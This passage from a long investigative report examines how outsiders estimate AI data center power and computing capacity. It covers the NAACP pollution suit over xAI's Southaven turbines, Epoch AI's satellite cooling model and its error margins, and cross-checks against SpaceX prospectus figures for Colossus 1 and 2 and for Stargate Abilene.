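The low turbine counts did little to weaken the case against the plant. A plant is a major source if it could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, and the NAACP's engineering expert calculated that 27 turbines could emit about 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides and that 33 could emit 2,508 tons. MZX Tech's own modeling gave almost 425 tons for the 41 permanent turbines that the state approved in March, which have stricter controls. By the fall, the alleged total for the temporary turbines had passed 5,000 tons, according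 to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. These figures are potential emissions, and nobody has published measurements from the exhausts. The July order requires MZX Tech to test only the SMT-130s, the cleanest turbines on the site.

After the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction in May, xAI moved to dismiss the suit, arguing that the turbines were mobile and that private groups had no constitutional right to bring such cases. On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and end it, arguing that only the executive branch can decide whether to enforce the law and that the plant powers AI models important to the military. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* (2026), a law firm's analysis, pointed out that the EPA's January rule seemed to contradict the government's position. The court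 postponed the injunction hearing it had set for August 24.

On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but held that the Clean Air Act does not give it the power to end a citizens' suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has that power, as Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

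On October 30, Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She found that MDEQ had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but that the court did not have to follow that view and that the turbines are not mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling removes xAI's main defense for running the turbines without permits, but Brown has not yet decided whether the company broke the law or owes penalties.

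Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that news reports of the ruling gave different turbine counts, with CNBC reporting 27 and TechCrunch 35. The higher number matches the law center's count in Memphis the year before, but no count in Southaven.

### The images as evidence

The NAACP's lawyers put aerial, thermal and satellite images in their complaint. The thermal evidence was Jones's picture from the plane. Floodlight's footage has been used more publicly, on Earthjustice's web page about the case, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*.

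In Southaven, neither thermal survey was essential to proving that the turbines ran, because xAI's consultant had told the state in writing that they were operating. The NAACP's lawyers cited his email when they told the court that all 18 were powering the data center by November. In Memphis, by contrast, the mayor had said that most of the turbines were off, and only a thermal image could contradict him. Brown did not test the images in the October ruling, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. Thermal images could matter more if the court sets penalties, because those depend on the number of days of violation and each image shows which turbines were hot on a particular day.

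The lawyers also used ordinary photographs to argue that xAI had built something permanent. The photographs showed concrete pads, rows of transformers and two white buildings that the lawyers took for electrical switch houses. Under federal rules, permanent construction at a major source cannot begin without a permit.

Thermal flights could also help check compliance with the July order. It required 11 of the TM2500s to stop by August 28, 2026, which would leave 58 turbines in service, and the last must stop by July 14, 2027. MZX Tech must report every two weeks which turbines it has shut down. The order does not require the company to remove them, so a satellite image could show all 69 still in place even if the company had complied. Hot exhaust from a turbine past its deadline would be strong evidence of a violation.

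## Epoch AI's database and its model of cooling equipment

xAI's turbines gave outsiders something to count, but most data centers draw their electricity from the public grid and have no power plant beside them. Investigators can count their cooling equipment instead. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI called cooling "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption". Epoch AI's database began with 13 American sites and has since expanded to other countries. It covers an estimated 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide.

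### Finding a site

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news stories, social media and other people's databases. These sources often name only a city or a county, so the researchers search the area in Google Earth and in free Sentinel-2 images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of newly cleared land there, with buildings that matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

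The researchers tell a data center from a warehouse by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. If they can't determine the location from the images, they use AI tools to search permits and other documents for an address. With a few exceptions, they include only data centers that open in 2024 or later, and planned ones only if construction has begun and looks likely to finish.

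Once Epoch AI has a data center's location, it follows construction in satellite images. By default, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after workers finish the roof, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. The database therefore often lists a building as operational because it looks ready, without anyone having seen it running.

### From fans to megawatts

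The researchers then identify the kind of cooling, because each kind has its own formula. Misidentifying it can cause a larger error than miscounting the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 GW.

Next they count the cooling units and the fans on each one, and measure the fans and each unit's footprint. The chillers at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have 24 fans each.

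To turn these counts into megawatts, Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to fit regressions, formulas that predict a unit's cooling capacity from features visible from above. The formula for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, and the one for cooling towers also uses the fans' width. If capacity rises in proportion to the area a fan sweeps, misjudging the width of a 5.5-meter fan by one 30-centimeter pixel changes the estimated capacity by about 11 percent.

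The regression gives the capacity of one unit. The IT power of the building follows from it:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is there because computers are not the only source of heat. Power supplies and lighting also produce some, and the cooling system has to remove it. The cooling capacity should therefore lie somewhere between IT power and facility power, which means that the overhead is more than 1 but less than the peak PUE. A second formula gives the power of the whole site:

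Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI uses default peak PUE values of 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. It chose these after looking at published averages: 1.44 in an Uptime Institute survey of data centers of 30 MW or more, 1.35 in a SemiAnalysis article about a typical rented facility, and 1.09 across Google's data centers in 2025. It departs from the defaults when it has evidence about a particular site, such as the use of air cooling, which tends to have a higher PUE than evaporative cooling.

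When an estimate starts from cooling equipment, a wrong PUE affects only the facility power, which is 17 percent higher at a PUE of 1.4 than at 1.2. But some estimates start from a permit or a utility's figure for the whole site, which researchers divide by the PUE to get the IT power. A wrong PUE then also makes the IT power wrong, along with every chip estimate based on it.

### From megawatts to chips

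Companies sometimes disclose how many chips a site has. Epoch AI can then calculate the IT power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead is the ratio of IT power to GPU server power. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. Epoch AI trusts the method based on chip counts more than the cooling model, but chip counts are harder to obtain.

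Even a disclosed chip count can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. Epoch AI checks other sources when it can, and has found that the industry usually means 50,000 chips.

For most sites the calculation has to run the other way, from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

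The server overhead is the ratio of GPU server power to the power of the AI chips alone. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI calculates it from data sheets. For all other chips, it uses 1.74 for the two overheads combined, a ratio taken from Nvidia's GB200 rack. Its chip counts for Google and Amazon sites therefore often depend on a power ratio from Nvidia hardware.

The formula also requires the type of chip, which the researchers usually infer from who owns the data center and when it opened. They assume that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. For example, they assign a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, the TPU v6e and v7, to a Google data center that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia B200s to a Microsoft one that opened by mid-2025. This risks circular reasoning, because Epoch AI's figures for the chips that xAI owns, and some of those for Amazon, come from its analysis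 of their data centers. Epoch AI says it leaves those figures out when it infers chip types. According to its documentation, each chip record in the database labels both the type and the number of chips as "Company disclosure" or "Estimate".

The last steps convert chips into computing capacity:

Performance = number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip

H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

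The divisor is the 8-bit performance of one H100. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that, 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Most training runs don't use it.

The estimate for Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses, illustrates the calculation. On October 31, 2026, it rose to 210 MW of IT power and 125,600 TPU v7 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log of changes to the database. That is about 1.67 kilowatts per chip, and dividing by 1.74 gives 960 watts for the chip alone. A TPU v7 does about 2.33 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the site has 293,000 H100-equivalents.

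The database also gives each site's capital cost. Epoch AI calculates this by multiplying the site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, so it cannot be used to check the other figures.

### The cooling towers in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates its cooling model with Google's campus in northwest Omaha, Nebraska. The air permit is in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC, which represents Google there, according to 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*.

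Epoch AI's picture shows one building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The caption compares the model's result, 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, with the permit, which allows the towers to circulate 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute equals one "cooling tower ton", so this flow equals 48,160 tons. At 15,000 Btu an hour (4,396 watts) per ton, the total is 211.7 MW, less than 1 percent above the model's result.

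However, the permit's figure of 144,480 gallons a minute covers two buildings, while the published example counts the seven towers of only one. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025) lists 14 towers in the two buildings. They have 28 cells, one for each fan, and each cell circulates 5,160 gallons a minute. Seven towers would circulate half as much water, 72,240 gallons a minute, which converts to about 106 MW.

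Either the model gave 210.5 MW for all 14 towers and the caption describes only half of them, or it gave 210.5 MW for seven towers, which was twice the correct figure. Epoch AI's other figures for the campus suggest that the caption is wrong. *Google Omaha* gives each building 79 MW of IT power, or 158 MW for the two. If a single building had 210.5 MW of cooling, its cooling capacity would be nearly 2.7 times its IT power, when the ratio should be below 1.2. With 14 towers across both buildings, the ratio is 1.33. That is still somewhat high, but it would fall to 1.14 if one tower at each building were a spare, and part of the cooling capacity may be for heat from the chillers' own compressors.

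The backup generators support the same reading. The permit lists 81 large diesel engines for the two buildings, which together can burn fuel at a rate of about 590 MW. Large diesel generators convert roughly 35 to 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, so these could supply between 205 and 235 MW. Epoch AI's 158 MW of IT power, multiplied by Google's default PUE of 1.2, gives 190 MW for the two buildings. The generators could supply that much, but not enough for two buildings that each needed 210 MW of cooling.

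The model therefore probably matched the permit, at about 7.5 MW per fan against 7.6. But the permit gives the flow of water, not the amount of heat, because the state needs the flow to account for the mineral dust left in the air by droplets that escape from the towers. Converting 3 gallons a minute into one ton assumes that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit in the tower. If Google designed its towers for 15 degrees, the same flow would carry 50% more heat, about 318 MW, and the close match would be a coincidence.

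Omaha also can't be used to test prediction, because Epoch AI lists the draft permit as a source for its Omaha entry. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy invited comments on the draft from August 14, 2025, almost three months before the database opened (*Westwood Solutions LLC*, 2025).

Any error in the Omaha figures probably affects other Google sites. In Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*, Google's eastern campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, has three buildings with a total IT power of 237 MW, the same as three buildings in Omaha. The newest building in Council Bluffs also has seven towers, although the tower models vary slightly.

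### How large the errors may be

Epoch AI's widest published error figure comes from the product specifications. A cooling unit can remove between half and twice the heat the model predicts, depending on settings such as fan speed. Epoch AI has to assume typical values for these settings.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value at sites where Epoch AI had another indication of size. Epoch AI's page on construction timelines gives a looser limit, a factor of 1.5, which may date from before the researchers tuned the model. Many of the reference values are also estimates. Some were calculated by multiplying the number of chips by server power and the overhead of 1.14, so when the two figures disagree by 20 percent, either could be wrong.

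Only two sites had a true figure for cooling capacity, and Epoch AI describes its estimates for them as "near-perfect". Omaha is evidently one of the two, so at least one of the "true" figures was converted from a water flow by a rule of thumb. Two sites would be weak evidence anyway, and the range of 77 to 118 percent comes from the sites the researchers used to tune the model.

In a footnote, Epoch AI says it expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. This margin is a better guide to accuracy at a new site than the narrower one for the reference cases, because a tuned model usually does worse on sites that were not used to tune it. Epoch AI attributes the figure to "additional analysis" and does not describe a test on held-out sites, so the figure is best read as an informed judgment.

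By that standard, if the estimate is 79 MW, the actual value is probably between 56 and 111 MW, though one estimate in five will be further off. This is accurate enough to expose a company that claims three times the capacity it has built, but not to show whether a campus advertised as 300 MW has only 250. When it launched the database, Epoch AI wrote that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins", which was too strong a claim for a single site with no other evidence.

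The margins can be wide. The guide by the Federation of American Scientists gives the range of Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 as about 200 to 500 MW and describes this as consistent with the expected 300 MW, but the range would also have been consistent with 450 MW.

Permits, chip counts and company statements can narrow the range, and Epoch AI uses several of them for many sites. Adding up the estimates for different sites also helps if their errors are independent, because high and low estimates partly cancel out. Errors in the model itself don't cancel out. If seven towers of the kind Google uses can support 90 MW of computers instead of 79, the estimate for every Google building of that design is too low by the same proportion, and so is their total.

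### What Heim and Pilz doubted

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the role of computing power in AI policy, doubted in late 2024 that satellite images reveal much about the number, type or power use of chips at a site. The Federation of American Scientists calls this view conservative, but its own guide, by an image analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database, is also cautious. It describes Epoch AI's results as approximations of capacity, not measurements of energy use, and concludes that images are valuable for checking construction "rather than for measuring compute or internal activities".

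The objection is weakest for power capacity. Heim and Pilz wrote before Epoch AI had published a method for estimating a site's power capacity from its cooling fans. Even an estimate that is off by 40 percent is useful, because sites range from under 50 MW to more than 1,000 MW. The method still requires visible cooling equipment, which Amazon's standard buildings lack.

On chip type, Heim and Pilz were right. Epoch AI gives every building in Omaha the same IT power but very different amounts of computing:

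| Building in Omaha | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The differences come from the chips that Epoch AI assumes Google will have installed by each date, which the images don't show. The same assumption explains why Epoch AI estimates 339,000 H100-equivalents for the three buildings in Council Bluffs and 199,000 for the three in Omaha, although their IT power is equal. If Google replaced the chips in Building 1 with current ones, the building's computing capacity could more than double without any change visible from above.

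A revision in November 2026 shows how large the resulting error can be. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity of a Huawei data center in Wuhu, China, by 45 percent, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, while its estimate of IT power barely changed, from 199 MW to 197 MW. It reduced the number of Huawei 910C chips from 100,700 to 22,800 and added three other types, including 83,600 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Purchases and product generations help narrow down the likely chips for Google or Microsoft. That information is poorer for Chinese companies, and a government checking compliance with an AI agreement would probably need it most where the owner had a reason to hide it.

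An image of a data center's cooling equipment can rule out some claims about how many chips it has, because cooling capacity limits the number of chips of a given type that can run at full power. But the estimated number comes from dividing the data center's power by the consumption of an assumed type of chip, so an error in the type also makes the estimate wrong.

Actual power use is also uncertain. Epoch AI says that data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A building in Omaha with 79 MW of IT power might therefore average 47 to 63 MW for its computers. The percentages come from general industry experience, not from the images.

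Thermal images could weaken this part of the objection. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal pictures from drones to judge whether a site is operating, and the Federation suggests trying thermal satellite images too. SatVu (formerly Satellite Vu) has released an image of an American data center and says the heat from rooftop chillers and transformers shows which parts of the site are active. SatVu sells these images, so it has an interest in the claim, but the claim is plausible for whole rows of chillers. It would be harder to support for Google's cooling towers in Omaha, which shed most of their heat as water vapor and so stay much cooler. To estimate megawatts from thermal images, someone would have to compare them with metered power at a site whose operator was willing to share its readings.

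## Checking xAI's compute claims for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

In 2026, SpaceX sold shares to the public and began renting its data centers to other AI companies. Investors and tenants needed to know how much computing capacity it had, so Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are among the few AI data centers whose owner has published both chip counts and power figures. Most of these figures are in the prospectus, which SpaceX released in May and amended on June 1 (SpaceX, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

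### Colossus 1

Elon Musk disclosed in a post on X that Colossus 1 had 230,000 chips: 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) converts this count into 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100-equivalents. Its timeline assigns 278 MW to the 200,000 older chips, or 1.39 kW each, and 62 MW to the GB200s, or 2.07 kW each.

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity. Anthropic put that capacity at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*.

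Musk's count was therefore about right, at most 5 percent too high. Epoch AI had taken the count from him, so the announcement is a check on Musk, not on Epoch AI. Anthropic may have repeated a number that SpaceX supplied, since Quartz (2026) attributes the figures to both companies, but as a paying tenant it has good reason to make sure the chips exist.

Anthropic's contracts are larger than the announcement suggested. They cover capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, according to the prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Measured AI, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, puts the total at about 325,000 GPUs. In *SpaceX*, Robonomics subtracts the 230,000 at Colossus 1 and concludes that Anthropic rents about 95,000 at Colossus 2. The 325,000 total is therefore no reason to revise the count for Colossus 1.

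The announcement is a weaker check on power, because "more than 300 MW" fits both 340 MW and 450 MW. The prospectus allows a closer comparison. In it, SpaceX reports about 130 MW for the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 and about 210 MW for 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2. If an H200 uses as much power as an H100, those ratios give 317 MW for all the chips at Colossus 1. Epoch AI's figure of 340 MW is 7 percent higher.

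Epoch AI's cooling model contributed little to this close agreement. Based on cooling equipment alone, the estimate for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The chip count narrowed that range, and most of the remaining difference between investigators' estimates comes from how much power they assign to each chip.

In September 2025, Epoch AI saw in satellite images that xAI had removed some chillers, was adding cooling towers and had not connected a new substation, so it cut the estimate in its timeline for the site from 340 to 268 MW. It restored the estimate to 340 MW from November 7 because the substation "was expected to power the building in Fall". But the Tennessee Valley Authority did not approve the extra 150 MW of grid power until February 11, 2026, according to Measured AI. Until then, the site had its first 150 MW grid connection and a permit for 15 turbines, which Measured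 AI adds up to nearly 400 MW. With only the 12 turbines visible in satellite images, the total was about 350 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site could therefore support between 250 and 285 MW of IT power, so 268 MW was probably the better estimate for those three months.

### What SpaceX means by compute power

SpaceX reports "Nameplate Compute Draw", which is the number of GPUs installed at the end of a quarter multiplied by the "all-in power draw" of each. This excludes cooling, power distribution losses and lighting, so it is smaller than facility power. But SpaceX does not explain what "all-in" covers, so the figure could be either GPU server power or IT power.

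Epoch AI believes that SpaceX means GPU server power. The power per chip doesn't settle the question, because SpaceX's figures fall between the two measures for both types of chip:

| Chip | GPU server power, from Epoch AI's Colossus 1 figures | SpaceX's compute power | IT power, from Epoch AI's Colossus 1 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.22 kW | 1.30 kW | 1.39 kW |
| GB200 | 1.81 kW | 1.91 kW | 2.07 kW |

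Any comparison between SpaceX's megawatt figures and an outside estimate of IT power is uncertain by up to 14 percent, the difference between the two measures.

SpaceX's 110,000 GB200s must be single chips rather than two-chip "superchips", because the power for each is 1.91 kilowatts and a superchip with its share of the server would need about 3.6 kilowatts.

SpaceX also warns that the measure "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization". It counts a chip once the company has installed it, even if the chip is not yet running. Fortune (2026) reports a company total of 400 MW for June 30, 2025, when Colossus 2 had not opened and Colossus 1 accounted for at most 317 MW. The other 80 MW or more must have been in chips at other company sites, or in chips installed at Colossus 2 but not yet powered.

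### The first cluster at Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a converted warehouse about eight miles from Colossus 1. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that it had grown from nothing to 200 MW in six months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives the same figure for the site's cooling, based on 121 air-cooled chillers, at about 1.65 MW each, in an image from September 8.

SpaceX later disclosed that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of compute power. The September estimates were 5 percent too low if that figure is IT power, or 16 percent too low if it is GPU server power, which would put IT power at 239 MW. Cooling capacity should be higher than IT power, so xAI probably added chillers before the whole cluster was running, or the chillers could remove more heat than the estimates assumed. Either way, the error was well within the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI expects for most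 of its estimates. SemiAnalysis published its figure eight months before the prospectus, which makes this one of the fairer tests of an outside power estimate.

Sources disagree about when the cluster started. Epoch AI bases its date on a satellite image from October 19, 2025, in which the battery yard beside the building looks complete and the turbines in Southaven look connected. It says earlier posts by Musk support this timing. Measured AI writes that xAI brought the building online in January 2026, with the same 110,000 chips as its first cluster.

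The prospectus is consistent with either date. SpaceX says it brought the first cluster online in 91 days but does not say when the count began, which must have been some time after xAI bought the warehouse in February 2025. It then took 64 days to bring the second cluster online. That gives December 22 if counted from October 19, or late March if counted from Musk's announcement in mid-January. Both are early enough for the company's March 31 total to include the second cluster.

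Evidence from the power supply favors the October date. Colossus 2 has only about half a megawatt of grid power, for general use, so its computers depend on the Southaven turbines. At least nine of those were hot in the thermal image of October 31, and xAI's consultant told the state a few days later that all 18 were operating. xAI might have run a few turbines for tests before it had computers to power, but it would have had no reason to run all 18.

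The January date probably comes from Musk's announcement that month about the site reaching a gigawatt. The first chips most likely began running in October or early November 2025, though xAI may have needed more weeks to get all 110,000 online.

### The gigawatt claim of January 2026

In mid-January 2026, Musk announced on X that Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. He said it would reach 1.5 GW by April, more than the peak demand of San Francisco, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*. The cluster was advertised as having 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes GB200 and GB300.

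Epoch AI replied on January 19. It agreed that Colossus 2 was running but wrote that the site probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May, because it lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. A Tom's Hardware article carried by 3DTested (2026) put the cooling capacity at about 350 MW.

At the power per chip that SpaceX later disclosed, 550,000 chips would use about 1,090 MW, not counting cooling. Epoch AI estimated that the cooling equipment in the images could handle about 350 MW, roughly a third of that. Even if this estimate was too low by a factor of 1.4, the true capacity would be 490 MW, less than half of what the chips would need. The cooling model is too imprecise to distinguish 350 MW from 450 MW, but that imprecision is too small to explain the gap between the estimate and Musk's claim.

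The 350 MW of cooling capacity in January was an upper limit on the computing that could run, and the actual amount was probably well below it. The first cluster had at most 239 MW of IT power, and the second does not appear in Epoch AI's timeline until April, when the first array of large dry coolers was complete. On that reading, the cooling capacity in January was 46 percent higher than the site's IT power because xAI was installing equipment ahead of the chips. Treating the 350 MW as the size of the working cluster would have given an estimate of about 160,000 chips instead of 110,000.

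Musk may have meant facility power, which would make his claim easier to meet. At Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4, 239 MW of IT power means about 335 MW for the whole site, or about a third of a gigawatt.

### Adding the sites together

SpaceX writes in its prospectus that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". This does not confirm Musk's claim, because the total is for March 31, ten weeks after the announcement, and includes a data center that Musk had not been talking about.

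Adding Colossus 1 to the January figures gives about 580 MW of IT power, or 810 MW of facility power. The January total passes a gigawatt, at about 1,160 MW, only if one counts both sites, includes the power for cooling, and assumes that the second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running. The last assumption is doubtful because the two clusters at Colossus 2 would have had 430 to 490 MW of IT power and only about 350 MW of cooling. The cooling estimate could be wrong by enough to allow it, so the images do not rule it out. Even then, Colossus 2 alone would not be the gigawatt cluster that Musk announced.

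SpaceX also claims in the prospectus to be the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". "Coherent" means that the chips can work together on one training run. Measured AI reports that fiber links connect the buildings for this purpose, which is some reason to treat them as one machine. However, the glossary defines "gigawatt-scale" as covering anything designed to generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt. A half-finished site can meet that definition, so the phrase is not evidence that a gigawatt of chips was running.

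Combining the two sites' capacity became harder to justify in May, when SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor. Colossus 1 accounted for about 300 MW of the gigawatt, and SpaceX was training its own next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

### How large Colossus 2 was in spring 2026

Estimates of the site's size in spring 2026 differ by more than 200 MW, mainly because of a second building, a former warehouse across the road in Southaven that some sources call Colossus 3. Epoch AI gives 490 MW of IT power for Colossus 2 on April 6. Measured AI gives about 450 MW for the Memphis building and 250 MW for the Southaven building, or 700 MW together.

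SpaceX's definition of Colossus 2 includes both buildings. Subtracting about 300 MW for Colossus 1 from the company's total of 1.0 GW leaves about 700 MW for the two buildings, which agrees with Measured AI's sum. But the two clusters that SpaceX says it had brought online account for only 430 MW, with 210 MW in the first and 220 MW in the second, which had 110,000 GB300s. About 270 MW of chips therefore belonged to neither cluster.

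These were probably chips for the next expansion that xAI had installed but not yet started. SpaceX wrote that this phase would add at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 MW "once fully operational", so it was not complete when the company filed the prospectus. Epoch AI's image from April 6 supports this. It shows construction only beginning on the dry coolers for what Epoch calls Building 2. That building is probably the Southaven warehouse, and if so, a full 250 MW was very unlikely to have been running there a week earlier. Colossus 2 therefore had about 700 MW of installed chips at the end of March, of which about 430 MW was in working clusters.

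Measured AI's chip counts do not match its power figures. It lists about 350,000 GPUs in the Memphis building and 200,000 in Southaven, which would use nearly 1.1 GW at SpaceX's power per chip. In the NAACP's lawsuit, xAI's lawyers gave the court the same total for the two buildings, "approximately 550,000 GPUs". Measured AI apparently combines power figures for March with a chip count from about June, after xAI had installed many more chips.

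In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026. These totals show that was too early, since the 430 MW in working clusters implies no more than about 690 MW of facility power at the end of March. The revised forecast of May was much better. Fortune reports that SpaceX had 1.4 GW of compute capacity across all its sites on June 30, which leaves about 1.1 GW for Colossus 2. The site therefore had a gigawatt of chips installed within two months of the revised date, though some of them may not have been running. Musk's forecast of 1.5 GW by April was wrong even if every chip installed by March 31 is counted, because facility power would still have been only about 1.1 GW.

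### Why Epoch AI's current timeline is not a test

The current version of Epoch AI's timeline for Colossus 2 matches the prospectus almost perfectly, because Epoch AI took its figures from there. It added up the power of the clusters that SpaceX described, treated the sums as GPU server power, and multiplied them by 1.14 to get IT power:

| Date in Epoch AI's timeline | SpaceX's clusters, added up | Multiplied by 1.14 | Epoch AI's IT power |
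|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 210 MW | 239.4 MW | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 430 MW | 490.2 MW | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | 830 MW | 946.2 MW | 946 MW |

The computing estimates also come from the prospectus. Each group of 110,000 chips adds 278,000 H100-equivalents, so the estimate doubles from 278,000 to 556,000 and then to 1,112,000 as SpaceX's chip count doubles. Epoch AI cites the filing at each step, and using a company's figures once they are available is sensible for a database that aims to be correct. But because the current timeline uses SpaceX's own figures, its agreement with the prospectus is not evidence that satellite images can measure a data center to within a megawatt.

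The change also makes Epoch AI's two Memphis entries slightly inconsistent. Epoch AI counts 2.07 kilowatts of IT power per GB200 at Colossus 1, where it used its own figure for the chip, and 2.17 kilowatts at Colossus 2, where it started from SpaceX's figure.

The remaining outside evidence is the cooling and power equipment in the images. For June 15, Epoch AI calculates that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. It takes this as confirmation that xAI had finished the expansion on time. The two calculations support a site of roughly the size Epoch AI lists, 946 MW, but both fall below that figure, and the researchers already knew the total they were trying to confirm.

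SpaceX's next disclosure was a better test of Epoch AI's estimate, which was too low. Subtracting Colossus 1 from the company's 1.4 GW on June 30 leaves about 1.1 GW for Colossus 2, compared with 830 MW of GPU server power in Epoch AI's timeline. The court filing supports the higher figure, because 550,000 Blackwell chips plus the 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 would use 1.41 GW at SpaceX's power per chip. Epoch AI's 830 MW corresponds to 440,000 chips, 20 percent fewer than 550,000.

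The gap comes mostly from how Epoch AI used the prospectus. SpaceX had written that the expansion would add "at least" 220,000 chips and "over" 400 MW, and Epoch AI used these minimums as its estimate. It described the result as "at least" 830 MW, but gave the headline figure of 946 MW without that qualifier. Epoch AI updated the page on August 12, eight days after Fortune's report, and kept the figure.

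Epoch AI's estimate may still have been closer to the amount of computing that could run. If SpaceX's 1.1 GW is GPU server power, the site would have needed more than 1.2 GW of IT power to run every installed chip at full load, and Epoch AI had found equipment for only 850 to 900 MW two weeks earlier. Some of the chips probably lacked cooling or electricity, as others had in March. Images of cooling equipment and SpaceX's count of installed chips measure different stages of construction, and they can differ by several hundred megawatts at a site growing this fast.

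Colossus 2 has since grown faster than Epoch AI expected. SpaceX reported 1.7 GW of compute capacity for September 30, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). If all the growth since June was at Colossus 2, the site had about 1.4 GW of chips by the end of September, or up to 1.6 GW of IT power. In August, Epoch AI forecast that the site would reach 1,531 MW in February 2027, when workers should finish a third building. xAI seems to have installed roughly that much about five months early, though SpaceX has not disclosed how many of the chips were running.

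## Stargate Abilene, measured from six kinds of evidence

OpenAI's main campus, in Abilene, Texas, is easier to cross-check than xAI's sites in Memphis, because more than one company has published figures for it. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, designed and built the campus. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion program by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. In April 2026, it was the only one of the seven American Stargate sites that was operating. Others, such as those in Shackelford and Milam counties in Texas, were still under construction. The campus has eight buildings of about the same size, so investigators can multiply an estimate for one building by eight to cover the whole site.

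### Six figures for one building

Epoch AI has six sources for the power capacity of each building. Their values range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Its methodology gives the range but not the six values. Some are direct reports of capacity, and others come from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. Epoch AI also mentions the substations and gas turbines as evidence. The table reconstructs each kind of evidence from public documents, so its figures may differ from Epoch AI's.

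| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building | Origin of the main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned total | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW | Crusoe |
| Reported IT power | 103 MW × 1.4 | 144 MW | Crusoe |
| Chips | 50,000 × 2.07 kW × 1.4 | 145 MW | Crusoe, with Nvidia's specifications |
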